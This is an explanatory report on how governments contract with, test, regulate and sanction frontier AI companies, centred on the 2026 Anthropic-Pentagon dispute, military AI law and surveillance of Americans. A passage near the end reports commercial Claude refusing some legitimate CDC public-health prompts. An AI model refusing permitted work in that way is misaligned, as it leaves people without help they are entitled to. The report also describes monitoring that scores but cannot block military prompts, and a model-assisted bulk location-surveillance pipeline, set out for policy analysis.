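# Relations between governments and frontier AI companies: contracts, testing, regulation and state control

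## Who holds which powers over a frontier AI system

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that train general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Governments buy these companies' models for their offices, intelligence agencies and armed forces. They also test the models, write rules for them and sometimes restrict or penalize the firms that make them. In 2026, one company in the United States was subject to all of this at the same time.

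Definitions of a frontier AI system differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, includes systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. It counts as developers both the firms that train such models from scratch and those that significantly extend an existing one. California instead uses the amount of computing used in training. According to the National Law Review, its law covers anyone who has begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers whose revenue, including affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous year. The performance threshold rises as the best systems improve, but the computing threshold is fixed and covers more firms as chips get cheaper, so a state agency has to review California's definitions every year.

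### Why states depend on a few firms

Cost keeps the group small. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of staying at the leading edge rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems.

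The companies mostly rent their computing power. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. When a government deals with an AI company, a third party therefore often owns the computers that company uses.

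States want these models for many purposes, and cyber operations show why most clearly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that, over eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. In a joint British and American test in July 2026, the strongest American models completed a 32-step simulated network attack in six or seven of every ten attempts. The same attack would take a human expert about twenty hours. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. Ordinary customers would be able to do less with the models, but an intelligence agency would probably ask for the safeguards to be switched off too.

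Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit the bargaining power that this dependence gives the companies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that these models have already caught up with closed ones, so the dependence will not last. But Epoch AI later found, in October 2026, that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber work. A government can use an open-weight model instead if it has time to wait, which it may not have during a conflict.

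### What each side needs from the other

Companies need some things that only a state can supply, or that only a state can supply quickly. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, faster permits, tighter controls on chip exports to adversaries, quicker security clearances for industry staff, and classified channels between laboratories and intelligence agencies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives a reason for the last two requests. With private money, a laboratory can reach the fourth of the think tank RAND's five security levels, defense against highly sophisticated attackers, in two to three years. The fifth level generally takes longer and needs a government partner.

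Defense revenue matters less to a frontier AI company than what a government can take away. The Pentagon contracts of July 2025 were capped at $200 million each, which would pay for about two days of Anthropic's computing at the rate of late 2026. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing warned that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and hurt its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found the Pentagon among the listed risks. OpenAI has sought legal certainty through a framework, examined in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that would write the main state AI laws into federal law and then stop the states from adding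 their own.

Within government, the military has been the most explicit about what it wants. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, said in a January strategy memorandum that it wants the newest models in use within 30 days of public release, under contracts that permit "any lawful use" (Department of War, 2026). The military also wants reliability. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes the fear that a supplier's policies, software updates or withdrawal of service could narrow what a sovereign military can do.

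Governments also want to keep their own operations secret and to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals and rivals. These aims conflict. Secrecy keeps the public from judging whether a use is safe, and speed leaves less time for testing. The Department of War favored speed, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behavior matches what people intend.

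### Five government roles, and how they conflict

A government can deal with the same company in at least five roles, including customer, tester and regulator. As a customer, it wants a useful and compliant product. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. As a tester, it looks for dangerous abilities. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, does this testing. As a regulator, it imposes binding duties, as California did in 2025 with its frontier AI law, SB 53.

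A government that invests in a company also has a financial interest in its growth. The US government already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes government shareholdings in AI companies, cites reports of preliminary talks about federal shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. The last of the government's roles is enforcer. In the United States, enforcement tools include export controls, which restrict the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreigners, and the supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. The designation bars the supplier from specified contracts.

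Several of these roles conflicted in early September 2026. On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described Anthropic and the government as "in tune together". The next day Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, posted that the company "is still a designated supply chain risk". The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports both officials' statements and adds that a federal judge, Rita Lin, had cited the government's use of Mythos a week earlier when she found that its professed security concerns were not earnest. The government's roles as enforcer and customer had also conflicted in June, when parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after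 the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

One defense of this conduct is that a model can be excellent at finding software flaws and still be a poor choice to build into weapons, if its maker may object to how the military uses them. On that view, the NSA and Michael could both be right. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld one designation later that month. Even so, other firms have to guess which official to believe. Simona Grossi, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told FedScoop that they might avoid the company for fear of becoming the next target.

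The Commerce Department has a similar problem because it both houses CAISI and imposes export controls. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that in June 2026, CAISI's head was holding technical meetings in Washington just after Commerce Secretary Lutnick had imposed export controls on Anthropic. A company that shows CAISI a weakness also shows it to the department that can halt its foreign sales, which gives the company a reason to hold back even when cooperation is otherwise in its interest.

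### The five decision rights

"Control" of an AI system covers several powers, which different parties can hold. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) starts from the observation that frontier AI has "no single centre of control". The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a state can take over particular decisions long before it seizes a company. Most of the disputes concern five of these decision rights.

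Visibility is the power to find out what a company is training, how the model performs on safety tests, and what has gone wrong during development. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI claimed some of this power for the government. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to report test results and information about large computing clusters.

Whoever holds the right over use decides what a model may do and for whom. A company exercises this right through its usage policy, which lists the uses a customer agrees by contract to avoid, and by training the model to refuse some requests. This right was at stake when Anthropic insisted on two exceptions to military use, for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans.

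Release is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available. It draws the most attention, perhaps too much. Helen Toner, who heads a security research center at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that commercial pressure will rush any test required before a launch. Unreleased models can also leak, or staff can misuse them. She favors assessing each company's best models every quarter instead, which relies more on visibility than on release.

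Custody means holding the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Grogan concludes that a government with its own copy can use the capability on its own terms, since no supplier can switch it off. This is true of the copy it holds, but that copy becomes outdated, and a military that wants every new model within 30 days still depends on the supplier to deliver the next one. Publishing the weights ends exclusive custody, and *Who Can Say No?* notes that there is then no company in which to place a supervisor.

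Ownership brings shares, votes and profits, but it does not automatically bring the other four rights. For example, a state with a passive minority stake may know less about a model than a tester with no stake.

People who agree on the dangers still assign these rights to different bodies. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five American proposals. OpenAI's 2023 plan gave most tasks to its own teams and deployment decisions to a joint board with Microsoft. A plan from three civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, relied on federal agencies, Congress and independent auditors with full access to data.

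The table shows who typically holds each right under six arrangements. Real systems mix them.

| Arrangement | Visibility | Use | Release | Custody of weights | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation | Company, which shares what it chooses | Company | Company | Company | Private |
| Procurement | State, for what it buys | Both, by contract | Company | Company; sometimes a copy on state networks | Private |
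| Regulation | State, as far as the law provides | Company, within the law | Company, once it meets legal duties | Company, under security rules | Private |
| Licensing | State | Company, within the license | State | Company | Private |
| Soft nationalization | State | Both, with priority for the state | Both, with a strong state voice | Company, often in facilities the state helps secure | Private, perhaps with a state stake |
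| Full nationalization | State | State | State | State | State |

Soft nationalization here means growing state control over privately owned companies through access, conditions and priority rights, without a takeover. The American position in late 2026 fits several rows of the table. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, no federal statute required a license to release a model, yet by July the White House was dictating which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. De facto licensing means that companies need approval in practice, though no law requires it.

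### From Project Maven to the contracts of 2025

Companies once controlled military use of their work more bluntly, by withdrawing from projects. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used software to identify objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the image recognition. Several thousand Google employees signed a protest letter in the spring of 2018. That June the company told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Maven continued with other suppliers, including the data-analysis firm Palantir.

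By 2026 the leading American companies had largely dropped this reluctance. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google gave up its weapons pledge in February 2025. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Pentagon signed up both companies, Anthropic and xAI in July 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. The four firms had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

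Anthropic went on to resist the Pentagon hardest, but it too accepted military work and fought over its limits. Even during the dispute, it stressed that it had been the first frontier company on classified government networks and had supported American forces since June 2024. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Anthropic's model Claude had become a crucial component of Palantir's Maven program, the project Google had abandoned over the principle of military work.

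### Main events, 2024 to December 2026

- January 2024: OpenAI removes the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy.
- June 2024: Anthropic begins its work on classified US government networks.
- August 1, 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- August 29, 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor.
- September 29, 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a broader forerunner of SB 53.
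- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's 2023 order on AI.
- February 4, 2025: Google drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons.
- June 3, 2025: The Commerce Department turns the AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- July 2025: The Pentagon awards contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- September 29, 2025: SB 53 becomes law, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records.
- January 9, 2026: The Department of War orders "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts.
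- February 27, 2026: The Pentagon announces that it will designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- March 9, 2026: Anthropic challenges the designation in court.
- April 2026: Press reports reveal that the NSA is using Mythos.
- June 2026: An executive order creates a voluntary path for pre-release testing.
- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdraws both.
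- July 1, 2026: Commerce clears the models' return, report Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.
- August 2026: The administration tells leading companies that it will review new models, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).
- August 27, 2026: Judge Lin rules for Anthropic and strikes down one designation.
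- September 25, 2026: A federal appeals court upholds the other designation.
- October 13, 2026: Anthropic seeks a rehearing by the full court, reports The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.
- Early November 2026: The administration withholds details of its testing framework, reports The Information (November 2026), in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

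## What the law lets governments do with AI in war and surveillance

A contract that permits "any lawful use" restricts a military only as far as the law does. In the United States, the Constitution and the treaties on the conduct of war are the hardest parts of that law to change. Congress can amend statutes, and the executive branch can rewrite presidential memoranda and Pentagon directives on its own. Much of what people cite as the law on military AI consists of these memoranda and directives.

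### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, points out that the directive is internal policy, not a statute. The directive does not ban such weapons. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Hendrix (2026), in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, that it only sets up a process for senior leaders to review them and decide whether to approve them.

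The directive's central standard requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The standard does not require a person to approve each shot. A captain who decides when to switch on a ship's missile defenses may already have exercised enough judgment, even if the system then picks out each incoming missile by itself.

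The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes two rounds of senior review in addition to the ordinary weapons review. Three officials must approve the system before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

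Many systems are exempt from review by these officials. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists the exemptions, which include human-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against attacking equipment, and weapons that use non-lethal force against objects. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that either no program had met the criteria or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. In 2023 it was still unclear whether any weapon had gone through the review. The review may well have discouraged some proposals, but there is little public evidence of how it works in practice.

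The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the secretary of war 90 days, until about September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. A supplier whose contract relies on the directive without naming a dated version therefore depends on a text that its customer can rewrite every year.

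The directive also covers little of what militaries mostly use frontier models for today. A language model that sorts intelligence and proposes targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon, because the officer still decides. Rosen says such systems are already used in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and that neither policy nor law has adequately addressed the harm they may do to civilians. CSIS would treat the whole software-driven sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which could bring some of this software under review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

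The law of war applies whatever the directive says. Armed forces must distinguish military targets from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, and Toh doubts that fully autonomous weapons can do either reliably. If he is right, "any lawful use" already excludes many of them. But the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to decide whether a weapon is lawful, and a supplier that disagrees has no obvious way to get a ruling before the weapon is used.

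### Surveillance of Americans

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so the government usually needs a judge's warrant to search a home or tap a phone. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a special court that issues secret orders for intelligence work inside the country.

The rules are looser for foreigners abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, has let agencies collect foreigners' messages without a separate court order for each target. A 1981 executive order governs most other collection overseas. Under both, agencies also collect messages from Americans who communicate with those foreigners. Under the executive order, the attorney general approves the procedures for what an agency may do with the Americans' data, and no court is involved.

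Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed with Toh, thought domestic surveillance was outside the Pentagon's traditional work and more a job for the NSA or the FBI. Toh replied that the NSA is part of the Pentagon, and that outsiders do not know how much data the two share or which systems contain Claude.

Agencies can also buy data. Phone apps and advertisers record where people go, and data brokers sell the records to companies and governments without separating Americans from everyone else. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's past locations from a phone company. The Court called its ruling narrow and did not address collection for national security. In January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it did not think *Carpenter* required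 a warrant to buy or use commercial location data. Its staff had searched the American part of its data five times in two and a half years, each time with internal approval.

Suppose a defense intelligence agency wants to know who visits an office in Virginia that it associates with a foreign government. It buys a bulk file of phone locations and uses a model to match the phones to names.

| Step | Warrant? | Reason |
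|---|---|---|
| Apps record phone locations and a broker compiles them | No | The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private firms |
| The agency buys the file, with Americans in it | No, as the agency reads the law | *Carpenter* concerned records that the government demanded, not records it bought |
| The model finds the phones that visited the office, and where each one spends its nights and working days | No, though critics dispute this | The agency already holds the data; only its internal rules apply |
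| The model matches those addresses to names, using property records and purchased marketing lists | No, though critics dispute this | The records are public or for sale |
| The agency asks a phone company for one named American's past locations | Generally yes | *Carpenter*, though the Court left national security aside |
| The agency taps that person's phone or reads their email inside the United States | Yes, or an order from the intelligence court | The Fourth Amendment and the 1978 act |
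| Agents search the person's home | Yes, or an order from the intelligence court | The Fourth Amendment and the 1978 act |

The model does all of its work before the first step that clearly needs a warrant. By the time the agency goes to a judge, it has already gone through everyone in the file and picked someone out, and it can use what the model found to justify the warrant. Human analysts could have done the same work, but they would have had time for only a few phones, while a model makes it practical to identify thousands of people.

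Toh argues that analysis on this scale conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, but concedes that neither the Supreme Court nor Congress has directly addressed it. Duffy described buying, combining and analyzing such data as possible within a "purely lawful framework". Agencies have acted more in line with Duffy's description, but the courts may end up closer to Toh's view, since *Carpenter* itself relied on how much a long record of movements reveals about a person's life. Until a court decides, a supplier that has agreed to any lawful use has little contractual ground for objecting to the bulk purchase or the matching. Anthropic tried to cover this gap by contract when it refused to allow mass domestic surveillance.

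The June memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which adds no restriction on surveillance the law already allows. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

### What Congress has enacted and proposed

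Congress makes most of its rules for the military in the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the act for fiscal year 2026, which is in force. One provision of the act, summarized by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's duration.

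The same act requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI systems perform, including whether the systems are safe and lawful, and to develop testing standards for models widely available to the public. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* calls this framework "threadbare" next to guidance the Biden White House issued in 2024. President Trump's June memorandum has since rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. The act's testing duties remain, but they do not restrict the data an agency may buy.

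Democrats proposed tighter rules after the Anthropic dispute. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct domestic surveillance of Americans, and would ban most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would give a human commander the final say over what an autonomous weapon does. It would also require detailed records of how the military chose its targets and protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*.

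The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a milder version in June 2026, in its draft of the act for fiscal year 2027. According to Liang, the draft would require that human operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it down, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. It would also write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, although that year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills.

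The provision would stop the Pentagon from abolishing the review by rewriting its own directive. But the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and asks for supervision and a means of stopping the weapon. A system that chose its own targets while an operator watched could still comply, although Small Wars Journal (2026) says that the provision would effectively override the president's memorandum by keeping humans involved in decisions to kill.

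The firmest rule, in the Senate draft, would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. Gillibrand's bill would also prohibit AI that helps choose nuclear targets, but the Senate draft would not. The omission matters because a president with minutes to decide would depend heavily on the options and warnings the software had prepared.

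None of this was law by early December. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* says the House draft sped up the deployment of AI models and updated weapons policy but did not strengthen human control. A Senate vote to open debate on the bill failed 50 to 46 on July 14, with 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee released a final version on December 8 (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The Senate committee's rules will bind the Pentagon only if that version keeps them and becomes law.

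### What overseers can see

Congress has a right to more information than it usually gets. The law requires the executive branch to keep the intelligence committees fully and currently informed of intelligence activities, and committees can subpoena documents or call officials to testify. Yet Toh finds few reporting duties specific to military AI, and even fewer that inform the public. He calls the notice of waivers "the bare minimum". It also doesn't cover systems that never needed senior review, because they never need a waiver. Toh suggests that committees looking into military action in Venezuela and Iran could ask what the Pentagon used AI for and under what safeguards.

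Inspectors general, who audit and investigate federal agencies from within, can demand their agency's records and interview its staff. The Pentagon's inspector general has less independence than most because the secretary of defense can by law stop an audit or investigation that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if he judges this necessary for national security. The inspector general then reports the decision to Congress. Military targeting and surveillance are most likely to fall under that exception. The incident repository in the Senate draft would give investigators records to request that the Pentagon might otherwise never create.

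### The Geneva decision

On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. The Science Diplomat (November 2026), in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, reports that the governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

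A nonbinding text would not by itself make any use unlawful, so it would not narrow an "any lawful use" clause. The text could still influence how military lawyers interpret the existing law of war. For at least the next two years, American suppliers will have to rely on domestic law and their own contracts for any more specific limits.

### Whose job it is to fill the gaps

Critics of the Pentagon's position say that existing law was not written for surveillance on the scale AI allows. The claim is sound for purchased data, because warrant rules regulate how the government obtains information and place far fewer limits on what it infers from information it already has. This gap mattered less when analysis took many hours of human work. The claim is weaker for weapons, because the duty to spare civilians applies whatever the technology.

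Defenders of the Pentagon reply that the legislature should fill gaps in the law, not an unelected company through its terms of service. They have a good case, because a supplier's rule binds only that supplier's customers, can change whenever its management changes, and is hard to enforce. Duffy asked how Anthropic would know if its software were used in most of the country's license-plate readers. Toh, who sympathizes with the company's aims, also sees limits to relying on a company to enforce constitutional restrictions on the military.

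Both sides can therefore agree that Congress should act, but they differ over what should happen until it does. The Pentagon's view lets agencies do whatever the law does not yet prohibit, while Anthropic wanted to hold back two uses. The Pentagon's approach leaves more to elected officials, but it also gives the executive branch a reason to prefer that Congress do nothing. Congress has had years to deal with data brokers. In April 2024 the House passed a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

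*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes to reverse that incentive. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, prosecutions and military deployments at home, and ban AI from them by default. To use a system in one of these areas, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal covering the model, its safeguards, its test results and its permitted users. Congress could amend the proposal, and approving it would require an ordinary law. The process is based on the Senate's confirmation of senior officials, but both chambers would vote. Narrow AI systems would be approved in advance, as would development and testing. Federal employees who willfully broke the ban, and vendors who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

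The essay's main argument is that soldiers and civil servants fear prosecution and can refuse illegal orders, but an AI system built to obey would do neither. Such a system could eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy, so its design would matter as much as the choice of a department head. Rules written in advance cannot cover every such design, but legislators can judge a particular system put in front of them.

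The essay concedes that a gridlocked Congress might cripple the government's ability to use AI, and it recommends a new congressional office with its own technical experts. Congress could also hardly pass a law for each new model within the Pentagon's 30-day target. It could approve some kinds of updates in advance, as the essay suggests, but a new model can behave quite differently from the one legislators examined. The proposal looks more practical for a few large domestic systems, such as one that searches purchased data for suspects, than for the military's general supply of models.

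## How military contracts set the terms of use

A contract can rule out uses that the law allows. Most contracts for frontier models are secret, but Anthropic's lawsuit made public much of the company's dealings with the American military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on August 27, describes how Anthropic's model Claude reached military users and how much the company could control after that. The government did not dispute most of these facts.

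### From prototype agreement to classified network

Military use of a model requires an agreement, a security clearance for the company, an approval for the cloud service and a platform where soldiers and analysts can access the model. These steps overlap. Defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024 when it received its main cloud approval in June 2025 and its prototype agreement in July.

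That agreement, like those the Pentagon signed with Google, OpenAI and xAI the same month, was an "other transaction". Such deals cover research and prototypes and fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years and was worth up to $200 million. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that the rulebook supplies no default terms for such a deal. The parties can therefore negotiate broad rights of use for the government or restrictions sought by the supplier.

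Other ways of buying start from different terms. When an agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, the supplier's standard terms, including its usage policy, apply unless the parties change them. An agency that orders from the government's central catalog gets the terms the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiated. When an AI feature is added to an office software subscription, the existing agreement for that software covers it. A fully negotiated contract gives the agency the most say, but it takes so long that agencies often avoid it for AI.

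The prototype agreements paid for joint development as well as access. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, told Biddle that the contract documents show company engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance and targeting.

A company also needs a facility clearance to support classified projects. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In June 2025 the GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude for cloud systems at Impact Levels 4 and 5, the Pentagon's highest security grades for unclassified data. Secret data requires Impact Level 6. Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

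Anthropic reached most of its military users through other contractors. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers, on partners' platforms such as Palantir's Maven Smart System. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets on Maven during the war with Iran. She points out that in such an arrangement the developer's own agreement with the government may not settle how the military uses the model. A separate commercial agreement between the developer and the platform company, with different rights and remedies, may govern that use.

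Before a new Claude model goes into operation, cloud companies and the Pentagon test it. They check its security, give it prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Once the model is in place, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. It also cannot patch the model like ordinary software, because improving it means training a complete replacement. After delivery, Anthropic can therefore influence the model's use only through the contract and its choice of whether to supply the next model.

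### Three kinds of limit

Training sets the most basic limit on a model's use. Developers train a model to follow human intentions and decline some requests, and it keeps this behavior wherever it is deployed, including on a classified network. But it can still misjudge a request or act in ways its developers did not intend, and the risk grows when it carries out long tasks with little supervision.

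Monitoring and filters are separate software that runs alongside the model. On the commercial version of Claude, they can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes stop it. Claude Gov has only a reduced version of this software, which cannot block anything. It gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores.

Anthropic's usage policy is a promise by the customer about how it will use the model. By January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's platform partners was looser than the commercial one, allowing the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition and could not directly see how the military used the model.

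| Limit | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on a military system | Who can enforce it on a military system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behavior | Yes | Yes, adapted to government work | No one from outside; it holds as far as the training works, until a new model replaces the old |
| Monitoring and filters | Can detect and sometimes block | Records risk scores, cannot block | The government or its contractor, if either acts on the scores |
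| Usage policy | Full list of prohibited uses | Shorter list, with the two military exclusions | The parties to the contract, after the fact |

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The court did not say what the prompts were, but a model trained to be wary of questions about dangerous diseases would be likely to refuse some legitimate ones from a public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident in the lawsuit, but Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

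The CDC could report the problem because a refusal is obvious to the person who gets it, but a safeguard that fails to stop a harmful request may go unnoticed. On a classified network, the supplier would not see the failure unless the government told it, so the government has to find many of these faults itself.

### The January 2026 memorandum

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy in his strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services.

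Hegseth also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. The words "usage policy" could be read more narrowly, but a filter that blocks a lawful request to enforce a usage policy is hard to distinguish from the constraint Hegseth described. In a speech three days later, quoted by LexBlog, he defined responsible AI partly as AI "employed securely and within the laws governing the activities of the department", a definition that leaves no room for a supplier to add its own standard of responsible use.

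The memorandum also weakened some of the Pentagon's own checks. The Department of War made its 30-day target for new models a "primary procurement criterion" and created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Testing and certification were among the "blockers" that Hegseth wanted removed. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a critique of the memorandum, argues that the Pentagon granted these waiver powers while retirements, buyouts and job cuts were shrinking the staff needed to use them well. This criticism matters to the Pentagon's case against supplier limits because a buyer that asks to be the sole judge of safe use needs the people and time to judge it.

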